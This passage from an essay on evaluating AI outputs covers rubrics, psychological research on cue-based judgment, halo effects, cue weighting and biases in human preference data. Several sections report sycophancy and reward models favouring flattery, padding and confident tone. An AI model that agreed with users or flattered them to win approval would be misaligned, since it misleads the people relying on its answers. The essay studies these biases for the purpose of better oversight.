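The task was also much narrower than the ones in *RubricBench*. A good note records what the doctor and patient said, and o3 was given the transcript. Models may be quite capable of naming cues when the material lists them, but weak at it when that requires realising that a question has no answer.

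Human rubrics are also imperfect. While preparing data for an automatic rubric-writing method, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (*Rubricon*, 2026) noticed that the ideal replies written by HealthBench's physicians did not score highly on HealthBench's rubrics. They also dropped an entire set of chemistry tasks because experts had written vague or hedged criteria for them. Experts who can list what a good answer contains don't necessarily write such answers, and some of the listed items may matter less than the list implies.

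### Changing, missing and disputed criteria

People often don't know what their criteria are until they have seen some outputs. Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this in 2024 as "criteria drift," after watching developers build automatic graders. The developers needed criteria to start grading, then changed them as they graded. In a lens-model analysis, this drift would look like inconsistency, since the rater's early and late verdicts follow different rules.

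Drift is partly good, because it is how people discover cues. Someone who writes criteria from the request alone can include what the request makes predictable, but won't foresee every strange thing a model does with it. However, someone who looks at the outputs first may already have a favourite and write criteria to justify it. The test by Shah and colleagues can't detect this, because a rubric that rewarded an accidental feature of the favoured note would also pass. A sensible compromise is to revise the criteria freely on one batch of outputs, then grade a fresh batch without changing them further.

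Missing criteria are harder to deal with. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, in each of a set of medical answers by an AI model. They chose the errors without reference to the rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. But the rubrics of HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks often gave the altered answer the same score as the original. In one illustration, the score stayed the same even though the dose was a hundred times too high.

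The rubrics worked best when they included a criterion for the fact in question. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues deleted the criteria that checked specific facts from very detailed rubrics, and the share of ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. A physician writing a rubric can require the correct dose of a drug that the answer ought to mention, but can't write a line for every drug that an answer might mention unnecessarily. Such omissions limit what any list written in advance can do, but they don't show that people are poor at naming cues.

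Experts also disagree about what belongs on the list. The clinicians' tau of .38 to .57 means that, ignoring ties, two clinicians' rubrics put a given pair of notes in the same order only about 69% to 79% of the time. The figures don't show whether the clinicians named different criteria or weighted the same ones differently. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding items without consensus, which gives a cleaner rubric but would also discard a danger that only one of the two annotators had noticed.

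### Pooled lists and automatic discovery

Pooling several people's lists of criteria helps if they overlook different things. If two experts each independently miss 30% of the important criteria, together they miss only 9%, but if both miss the same 30%, the second expert adds nothing. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* describes a general rubric for medical AI that researchers drafted using 69 publications and then revised after feedback from assessors.

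Pooling several rubrics written by one AI model seems to help very little. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write five rubrics for each task and measured how closely the resulting rankings of answers agreed with those from expert rubrics. The best rubric had an average rank correlation of .364, and adding criteria from the other four gave .362. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that rubrics from one model are consistent with each other but differ a good deal between models, so pooling across models might work better.

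Looking for failures did help. Tkachenko and colleagues had the model write deliberately bad answers that the current rubric might let through. A separate AI reviewer listed the defects without seeing the rubric, and those the rubric had missed became new criteria. This raised the correlation to .388. Further steps, including a second round, raised it to .428, which is still far from matching the experts' rankings. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

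Another approach extracts criteria from choices that people have already made. *RubricHub* (2026) describes this as one of three ways to generate rubrics automatically, along with prompting a model directly and mining documents that people have written. Sun and colleagues took about 36,600 pairs of answers with a recorded human preference and asked a model how the two answers in each pair differed. They collected the replies in a bank of criteria, trained a program to pick and weight the right ones for each request, and added new criteria for the pairs that it still got wrong.

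On the *RubricBench* pairs, this method reached 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the same judge wrote. Some of the gain may come from the learned weights. The training data also came from one of the collections behind *RubricBench*, although Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text.

A machine can identify the cues nearly as well as people, at least on these pairs, if it has tens of thousands of human choices to learn from. People still supply the knowledge of what matters, but by choosing instead of writing it down. This suits the clinicians who could tell a good note from a bad one and couldn't say why. But this approach can only recover cues that influenced people's choices. If they never checked doses, their choices won't show that doses matter. The method also scored lower on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5% for human rubrics, which Sun and colleagues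 attribute to rare, high-stakes distinctions that people capture better.

Overseers can carry out Goldberg's empirical test by planting errors in answers, even when nobody knows the true quality of the outputs. They know the altered answer is worse and can check whether a new criterion lowers its score. Farrow and colleagues tried criteria aimed at particular types of error and, separately, a fact-check against retrieved sources. Both caught some errors that the rubrics had missed, but both also flagged some of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, since an AI model had written the originals too.

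## Reading one feature at a time

Once someone has chosen the cues, a rater has to judge each one. Psychologists have tested this skill by having people rate each cue and then combining the ratings with a formula. If the formula predicts the truth, the ratings must contain information, even if the person's own overall verdicts are poor.

### Sawyer's scheme

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies of clinical and mechanical prediction. Sawyer sorted the methods by how people collected the data and, separately, by how they combined it. Collection is mechanical when it needs no judgment, as with a scored test or a criminal record, and clinical when a person forms an impression, as in an interview.

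| Data | Combined in the head | Combined by a formula |
|---|---|---|
| A person's impressions | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| Test scores and records | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| Both | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |
| Data plus a prediction made by the other method | Clinical synthesis | Mechanical synthesis |

The formula did better than the clinician in every row. Pure clinical prediction did worst, and formulas did best when they had people's impressions as well as test scores, so the impressions added something that the tests had missed. Sawyer concluded that clinicians might contribute most by supplying judgments in an objective form for a formula to combine. The studies covered different tasks, so comparisons between rows are rougher than comparisons within a row.

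In the bottom row, clinical synthesis means that a person sees the formula's prediction and may adjust it. In the few settings that Dawes and colleagues discuss, this did worse than the formula alone. In mechanical synthesis, the person's overall verdict becomes one more number in the formula. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) write in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that this generally neither improves nor harms decisions, unless the verdict gets a lot of weight.

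In *Making decisions from an interview* (2000), interviewers rated people on several dimensions, and a formula applied to those ratings predicted better than a global judgment. Combining the two was the most accurate, so the global judgments must have contained information that the separate ratings lacked.

Even when experts beat formulas, it may be more because they read individual features well than because they combine them well. In one medical study that Dawes and colleagues mention, a critical-care specialist predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for seriously ill patients. But the specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories, and may have noticed valid signs that nobody had entered into the formula. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than judgments like the specialist's at predicting whether intensive-care patients would leave hospital alive.

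### Three pathologists and 193 slides

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease belongs in the "trait ratings" cell. Three pathologists rated slides from 193 patients on nine features and for overall severity. No effective treatment had been available to these patients, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how many months they had lived.

The overall ratings had a correlation of −.001 with survival, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Formulas that combined the nine feature ratings were related to survival, and Dawes and colleagues call that relation modest but significant. Einhorn developed the formulas first and then validated them. Validation matters here because fitting a formula to nine meaningless ratings of 193 slides would be expected to give an R² of 9/192, or an apparent correlation of about .22.

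The lens model equation helps to locate the fault. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, calculated what would happen if a formula that copied the pathologists' own weights replaced their overall ratings. The gain from such a replacement is

Δ = G·R_e − r_a,

and for these pathologists it was −.01. Since r_a was also about zero, G·R_e must have been about −.01. R_e was above zero, so G must have been close to zero. In other words, the way the pathologists weighted the features had almost nothing to do with the best way, and perfect consistency would not have helped them. The C term must have been close to zero as well, so the overall ratings don't seem to have contained any insight that the nine features missed.

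The comparison was uneven. The formulas took their weights from actual survival times, while the pathologists rated severity, which isn't quite the same as predicting survival. But the pathologists could use anything on the slide, including features outside the nine. The study is good evidence that their readings contained information, and weaker evidence about how well they could have combined that information if they had received more feedback.

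The small number of judges is a bigger limitation. With 193 slides, the standard error of a single judge's correlation is about 1/√193, or .07, so the study measured these pathologists fairly precisely. But three people are too few to estimate how much pathologists differ from each other. The average could also be near zero because one pathologist's overall ratings were slightly useful and another's had a slightly negative correlation.

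*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports a similar comparison with many more judges. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, with 23 to 30 assessors in each of three samples. After interviews, tests and group exercises, they rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as communication and leadership, and then gave an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared these ratings with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

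| Correlation with job performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Sum of the seven ratings | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best-fitting weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Best-fitting weights, corrected for chance | .18 | .36 | .27 |

Yu and Kuncel tested the best weights on the same candidates they used to fit them, which inflates the result. The last row applies a standard correction that Dawes and colleagues describe, (R² − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1)), where k is the number of ratings and n the number of candidates. After the correction, the seven ratings still predict about twice as well as the overall rating at company B, but their advantage almost disappears at company A. So assessors don't always waste what they have observed, though at company B they wasted a lot of it. They may also have had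 other information, such as résumés and test profiles, but if so, it didn't help them enough to close the gap.

Dividing a judgment into several ratings does not guarantee accuracy. In a parole study described by Dawes and colleagues, interviewers in Pennsylvania rated prisoners on their prospects under supervision, their risk of committing another crime, their risk of committing a dangerous crime and their potential for assault. About a quarter of those released failed on parole within a year. None of the four ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the highest correlation was .06. A formula based on the type of offense, the number of convictions and the number of prison-rule violations had a correlation of .22.

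Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the rating of assault potential correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime, while any past heroin use correlated .45. The pathologists had rated things they could see on a slide, but "risk of future crime" is a forecast, and asking for four forecasts instead of one doesn't turn any of them into an observation.

### Narrow questions about AI outputs

A developer can ask a rater to score a whole answer or to answer a narrower question, such as whether a source supports a particular claim, whether one step of a proof follows from the last, or where the first error is. Raters usually agree more on narrow questions. In *LongEval*, a 2023 paper, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues had annotators check whether long summaries were faithful to the original text. The standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 when they judged individual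 clauses instead of whole summaries.

Some of this improvement comes from averaging. If a rater makes 20 judgments with independent errors, the error in their average is about 4.5 times smaller than the error in a single judgment. The gain is real, but it doesn't show that people read a clause more accurately than they read a summary.

Agreement on single facts can be very high. For *FActScore* (2023), Sewon Min and colleagues had a language model split AI-written biographies into short claims, which people corrected and then checked against Wikipedia. Pairs of annotators gave the same label to 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system had written the biography. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time on which of two whole answers was better. The tasks are too different for the gap to measure the benefit of narrow questions, but agreement was higher on the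 narrower question, as expected.

The annotators' high agreement did not mean their labels were accurate. For their 2024 paper *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Jerry Wei and colleagues compared about 16,000 of these labels with those of an AI rater that used a search engine. The AI rater agreed with 72% of the human labels. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the AI rater right in 76 and the people right in 19. If that sample is typical, the people were wrong about roughly a fifth of all the claims. The annotators had used only Wikipedia, whereas the AI rater could search the whole web, so some of their errors came from their source and not from careless reading. Using the same source would also have made the annotators agree with each other.

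The result fits with the experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people with web access still misjudged a quarter of single sentences. Checking was also slow. At 25 ratings an hour, an answer with 20 factual sentences would take 48 minutes to check. Krishna and colleagues found that checking only half of the clauses reduced the work and produced nearly the same ranking of summaries as checking all of them (a Kendall's tau of .89). This works well for estimating average quality, but a rater who checks only half of a medical answer may miss an incorrect dose.

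Borgohain and Mariathas found that the HealthBench physicians still disagreed when answering narrow questions. Many of the criteria look narrow but require broader judgment. To decide whether a reply "asks for missing context", for example, a physician first has to decide what context was missing and how much of it mattered.

In code review, the hard part is often finding the error. In the 2024 paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models caught more bugs than contractors the company paid to review code. Answering "Where is the error?" may require the reviewer to understand the entire program, even though the question sounds more specific than "How good is this program?" "Does the program give the right output for this input?" is much easier to answer because the reviewer can run the program.

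Step-by-step labels on mathematics are more encouraging. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps of AI-written solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. The final-answer labels came from an automatic check, so this is indirect evidence about people, but it suggests that the human step labels contained information that the final answers did not.

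Narrow questions can also miss problems, because an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. A rater who checked each sentence of the chatbot's reply about ibuprofen for accuracy would pass all of them, even though the reply ignored a possible overdose. Someone has to read the question and the whole answer together, even if that person isn't good at turning their judgment into a score.

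### When one cue affects the reading of another

People's readings of different features influence each other. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were much too closely related. An officer who thought well of a man overall tended to rate him highly on everything. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*.

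A 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that an overall impression of someone can affect how people judge his individual features. Students watched one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Those who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students generally didn't realize this, and some thought his accent had made them dislike him, when it was closer to the reverse.

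Tone can affect how accurate an AI's answer seems. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a 2023 paper. They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, then had crowdworkers mark various kinds of error, including factual ones. The researchers carefully annotated some of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers had found, and were less likely to spot them when the answer was assertive. Surface features also sway people's overall preferences, but this finding is more awkward because tone affected the crowdworkers even when they were asked specifically about facts.

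Later experiments found related effects with other features. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People also overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. So tone can be a useful cue to accuracy if the two are related in the system being judged.

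Citations have a similar effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, also from 2025, Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Trust isn't the same as a judgment of accuracy, but the pattern suggests why halo effects are strongest where checking is laborious. A rater who hasn't opened the source has to guess whether it supports the claim, and can base that guess on the presence of a link.

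A formula can remove some of this contamination. Suppose a rater scores accuracy from 0 to 10 but unknowingly adds half a point for each point of assertiveness. An answer with a true accuracy of 6 and an assertiveness of 8 gets a 10. A better answer, with an accuracy of 8 and an assertiveness of 2, gets a 9. If the overseer has a separate measure of assertiveness, a formula can subtract half of it and recover the correct scores of 6 and 8. A regression fitted to enough answers of known accuracy would estimate this correction, giving assertiveness a negative weight even if it had no relation to the truth.

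This works only if the bias is fairly steady and the measure of assertiveness comes from somewhere else, such as a program or another rater. If the same person supplies both numbers, the halo may affect both. A simpler precaution is to have different people read different features, so that nobody's overall impression of an answer can affect all its scores. Meijer and colleagues make a similar recommendation for hiring, that people who collect information rate only the traits they were asked to assess and make no decision about the candidate at that stage.

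### What makes a reading reliable

The Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborn babies, is close to the best case for narrow reading. They give the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then add up the points. All five features can be observed, and the scale defines what each number means. For heart rate, 0 means no heartbeat, 1 means fewer than 100 beats a minute and 2 means 100 or more.

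Even trained experts find some features easier to see than others. *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease* (Holman, Matz and colleagues, 1983) measured how well nine pathologists agreed on the details they used to classify slides. They had comparatively little difficulty agreeing on whether nodules and lacunar cells, a distinctive type of tumour cell, were present. An overseer of AI outputs could likewise measure how well raters agree on each question, then rewrite or drop the questions on which they can't agree. Persistent disagreement means that some readings are wrong or that the question is unclear.

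Definitions matter more for words like "adequate" and "appropriate" than for words like "mentions". Two raters may notice the same sentence about stomach upset and disagree about whether it counts as a warning about bleeding. An overseer can settle this in advance by requiring the reply to name bleeding or to tell the reader what signs to look for. This makes ratings more consistent, but it can also make them less useful, since a badly chosen definition will lead every rater to the same wrong answer.

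Raters need enough time for the check they are asked to do. Someone with three minutes can open a cited page and look for a number, but can't review the research behind a treatment or trace a bug through several thousand lines of code. Raters without enough time will probably still answer, and their answers will then depend on tone, length and other things they had time to notice.

Extra time also won't help much if raters lack the knowledge to recognize a mistake. In the 2025 paper *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors and others from an AI model, and physicians had labeled each AI answer accurate or inaccurate. On average, participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'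 answers. People like these could still reliably report whether a reply mentions bleeding, names a maximum dose or tells the reader when to see a doctor, but judging whether that dose is safe for a particular 71-year-old takes medical training.

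## Weighting the features

A rater who finds a wrong dose, a useful warning and a dead link in the same answer has to decide how much each should count. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, the match between a judge's weights and the best ones (G) averaged .88 in tasks with two or three cues and .71 in tasks with more. If predictability and consistency stay at their averages of .79 and .80, that drop in G lowers achievement from about .56 to .45.

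People also did better when the cues deserved similar weights. G averaged .91 when the best weights were equal and .80 when each cue outweighed all the smaller ones put together. People did worse when cues overlapped, even after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for the number of cues. They suspect that people start a task expecting independent cues of roughly equal importance, and need a lot of learning when that expectation is wrong. AI answers are an unfavorable case because they have many cues, the cues overlap (long answers tend to have more headings and more sources), and one dangerous error can outweigh everything else.

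Expertise didn't obviously help. Experts had a lower average G than novices (.68 against .83), but they also worked on less predictable tasks. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for such differences, experts applied their weights more consistently than novices, but their weights were no closer to the best ones.

### Whether judges know their own weights

An overseer could ask raters how much each feature counts for them, but psychologists have long disagreed about whether such answers are accurate. To test this, researchers usually ask a judge to divide 100 points among the features, then compare the result with the weights from a regression on the judge's verdicts. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported serious discrepancies, with judges tending to overstate the importance of minor features and understate how much they relied on major ones. In a 1972 study of 13 professional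 stockbrokers, the correlation between stated and regression weights was only .34.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that these results may reflect poor tests more than poor self-knowledge. When asked how important a cue is, a judge may describe how well it predicts the outcome, not how much it affects the judge's own verdicts. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the comparison is between two estimates of the judge's policy, one from statistics and one from asking the judge. Either can be wrong. For example, if length and number of sources rise together, a regression may assign the weight to one when the judge was using the other.

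Judges seem to know their own weights better when they only have to recognize them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, asked people to pick their own set of weights out of several, and found much more self-insight than earlier research had. Clare Harries and colleagues later tried this with family doctors who had made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including the doctor's own, and chose the three that looked most familiar. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The doctors did about as well, at 50%, with charts of the importance ratings they had given at the time, so some of their errors may have been due to forgetting.

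The most favorable evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). People made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then stated the weights they had used. The correlation between a person's stated weights and those fitted to the person's choices averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. Many people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still .75 and .82 without them. Observers who saw all of a person's choices described that person's weights less accurately than the person did, which suggests that the choosers weren't just inferring their weights from their own behavior.

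These people were reporting what they liked, and the experiment set out the attributes for them. A rater scoring an answer's accuracy may respond to a confident tone without thinking of tone as a cue. It therefore makes sense to ask raters for their weights, preferably soon after they judge, but also to fit a regression to their scores. If the two disagree, the difference is worth discussing with the rater, whichever is wrong.

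### Why rough weights are often good enough

Poorly chosen weights may reduce accuracy surprisingly little. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents five comparisons that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published in 1974. For each task, they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing in advance only whether each cue raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives correlations with the true outcome.

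| Task | Judges | Judges' weights in a formula | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
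| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

The judges' weights did no better overall than random ones, even in a formula that applied them with perfect consistency. Knowledge beyond the direction of each cue apparently helped the judges little on these tasks. Their formulas may have done worse than the random ones in three rows because some judges weighted a cue in the wrong direction.

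Equal weights beat regression in three of the four rows with a comparison. Regression needs enough cases to estimate its weights, and Dawes says it can be expected to beat equal weights on new cases only if it has at least 15 or 20 cases per cue. Regression won easily in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, but equal weights won in the study of grades, which had 90 students and 10 cues.

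A small example shows why the exact weights matter so little. Take three cues, x₁, x₂ and x₃, that are uncorrelated with each other and standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the best weights are .5, .3 and .2. The best score and the equal-weight score are

B = .5x₁ + .3x₂ + .2x₃ and E = x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

Because the cues are uncorrelated, the covariance of B and E is .5 + .3 + .2 = 1. The variance of B is .5² + .3² + .2² = .38, and the variance of E is 3. The correlation between the two scores is therefore

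1 / √(.38 × 3) = .94.

That correlation is also the G of a judge who weights the cues equally. If R_e is .80, that judge reaches .94 × .80 = .75, only .05 below the best possible.

Now suppose the third cue should count against an answer, so the best weights are .5, .3 and −.2, but the judge still adds all three. The covariance falls to .5 + .3 − .2 = .6, the variances stay the same, and the correlation drops to .56. If the judge subtracts the third cue instead, the correlation returns to .94, even with equal weights. Getting the sign of one minor cue wrong therefore lowers the correlation far more than ignoring the differences in importance among all three.

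Even a correlation of .94 leaves some disagreement about individual answers. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two formulas order about 11% of pairs differently. At a correlation of .56, the figure is about 31%. Most of the 11% will be pairs with similar scores, so the disagreement may not matter for ranking chatbots, but it could matter when deciding whether a particular answer is safe.

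Equal weights also fail when one cue matters far more than the others. With best weights of .9, .05 and .05, the correlation is only .64. Adding three irrelevant cues to the original example and giving them the same weight as the others lowers the correlation from .94 to .66. This is a reason to keep a rubric short unless its author has evidence for the extra lines.

The cues must also be on comparable scales. Adding an answer's length in words to an accuracy score out of 10 gives a total that depends almost entirely on length. Weights also matter more when good features tend to exclude one another. In Dawes's example, the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80 if X and Y are unrelated, .93 if X and Y correlate +.5, and only .50 if they correlate −.5. Thoroughness and brevity tend to exclude one another, so an overseer has to decide how much each matters, and weighting them equally is one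 such decision.

### What people reward in AI answers

Companies rarely ask people to state their weights when comparing AI answers, but regression can estimate them from the choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices assembled by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ_i was +1 if it favored answer A, −1 if it favored B and 0 if neither had more of it. The regression then estimated a weight α_i for each feature:

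P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ α_i · φ_i)).

This weighted sum correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same collection. No single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of about .24, so four such features favoring the same answer would raise its chance of being chosen to about 72%.

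Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. These people also favored truthful answers, but when GPT-4 rated two answers as equally truthful, an answer could still gain votes by agreeing with the user.

Length had a large effect on Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site now called Arena. In the 2024 analysis *Does Style Matter?*, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added style features to the regression that ranks the site's models. The coefficient for length was .249, compared with .031 for lists, .024 for headers and .019 for bold text. When they left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to .111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so a regression without length attributes some of length's effect to lists. Estimates of formatting's effect that don't control for length will probably be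 too high.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), by Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues, used a different method and gave a less worrying picture of people. It tested length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using pairs of answers in which one version exaggerated a feature. Preference models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. Across the five features, the average correlation between the feature and people's choices was −.12, compared with +.36 for a strong reward model's choices. The results may differ from Arena's because a naturally longer answer often contains more information, whereas stretching an answer mostly adds padding.

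Raters also favor confident answers. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), examined human preference data used in training and found a bias against answers that expressed uncertainty. This bias is a mistake whenever the uncertainty is justified.

The most detailed recent measurements concern how much an answer agrees with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analyzed three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena records the votes of real users, and Community Alignment records the choices of people in five countries. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time in tests, rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing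 it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
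| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall pull toward agreement was modest, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. Much of the pull came from cases where agreeing was right, since an answer that rejects a fact should lose. Unlike the weights that Sharma and colleagues estimated, these gaps don't control for an answer's other qualities.

The bottom row is troubling because Arena's voters favored agreement most when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, while participants in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable answer. Higher stakes increased the preference for agreement on Arena from 7.8 to 16.3 points but reduced it in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9. Arena voters often judge replies to claims they believe, which would make agreement look like accuracy. But the collections also contain different models and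 questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who was judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest choosing more representative raters and balancing the different kinds of claim before training on the choices.

### Taste or error

Whether the weight an overseer gives a feature is a mistake depends on the criterion. Someone who wants a quick answer and picks the shorter of two correct ones is showing a preference. But if they are asked which answer is more accurate and pick the longer one because it looks thorough, they are making an error if length is unrelated to accuracy. When overseers are asked only which answer is "better", their choices can reflect both preferences and errors, and analyzing the choices alone can't fully separate the two.

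The overseer can separate accuracy from preference in advance by asking raters about each. For accuracy, the overseer also needs some answers that experts have checked. If length predicts the experts' results, it deserves some weight. If, relative to the other cues, length affects the raters' accuracy scores far more than the experts' results, the raters are giving it too much weight. Experts can't check preferences this way, although a person may choose differently after learning that an answer is false.

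A dispute over police ammunition in Denver shows how this separation can work. In 1974 the police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping someone from shooting back, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued for particular bullets and looked to ballistics experts for support. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the one then in use and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

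Dawes adds that only eight bullets were worth considering. Every other bullet was worse than some alternative in one respect and no better in the other, so any sensible weights would have chosen one of the eight. Disagreements about values may matter less than they seem to if experts first rule out the options that no sensible weights would choose. For AI answers, the public could likewise decide how much weight to give warmth or brevity, while pharmacists decide whether the dose is correct.

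Past decisions can't show which weights are legitimate. In the credit data that Weller and Barkett studied, the bank gave foreign-worker status a relative weight of .13, close to the .16 it gave housing.

### Fixing the weights openly

A developer can also fit the weights separately instead of leaving them to the rater or the reward model. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to score answers on 13 features, including factuality, readability, repetition and bias, and adds length as a fourteenth. It standardises the scores and fits a logistic regression to the differences in scores between the two answers in each pair, which gives each feature one visible weight. An ordinary preference model produces a single overall score without showing what went into it.

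In the main test, each method picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model. Claude 2, standing in for human evaluators, then compared that answer with one chosen at random from the same 16. One set of training choices came from HH-RLHF and the other from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

| Method | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, StackExchange |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
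| Separate features, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| One overall score, using Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The lower two rows give the fairer comparison, because both methods used the same underlying model. Separate features did clearly better on HH-RLHF, but the 1.6-point difference on StackExchange is well within the margin of error. Go and colleagues also trained each method twice, on different halves of the data. The two versions with separate features were closer to each other than the two versions with one overall score, as one would expect with only 14 weights to estimate.

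The separation was incomplete because one of the 13 features was "helpfulness", which is nearly the same as the overall verdict. Because the weights came from human choices, a formula like this will also copy any excessive human preference for length. But someone can see the weight on length and set it to zero, whereas with an ordinary preference model, the developer would first have to discover the bias and then find a way to train it out.

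A later design let the weights vary with the request. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Haoxiang Wang and colleagues trained a model to score answers on 19 qualities, with a small network that chose the weights based on the user's prompt. They also subtracted part of the verbosity score from each of the other scores so that answers would not score higher just for being long. The model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for a single-score model of the same size. Varying the weights makes sense, since correctness should count for more in a tax question than in a birthday poem, but it also makes them harder to inspect, because an overseer has to check how the network weights the qualities for each kind of request.

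The method of Sun and colleagues, which came close to human rubrics on difficult pairs, also learns its weights from human choices. A team without thousands of choices can still use a fixed formula. A team with 100 expert-checked answers and 14 features has only about seven cases per feature, well below Dawes's minimum, so it would probably do better to check the direction of each feature and weight them equally.

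### Teaching people better weights

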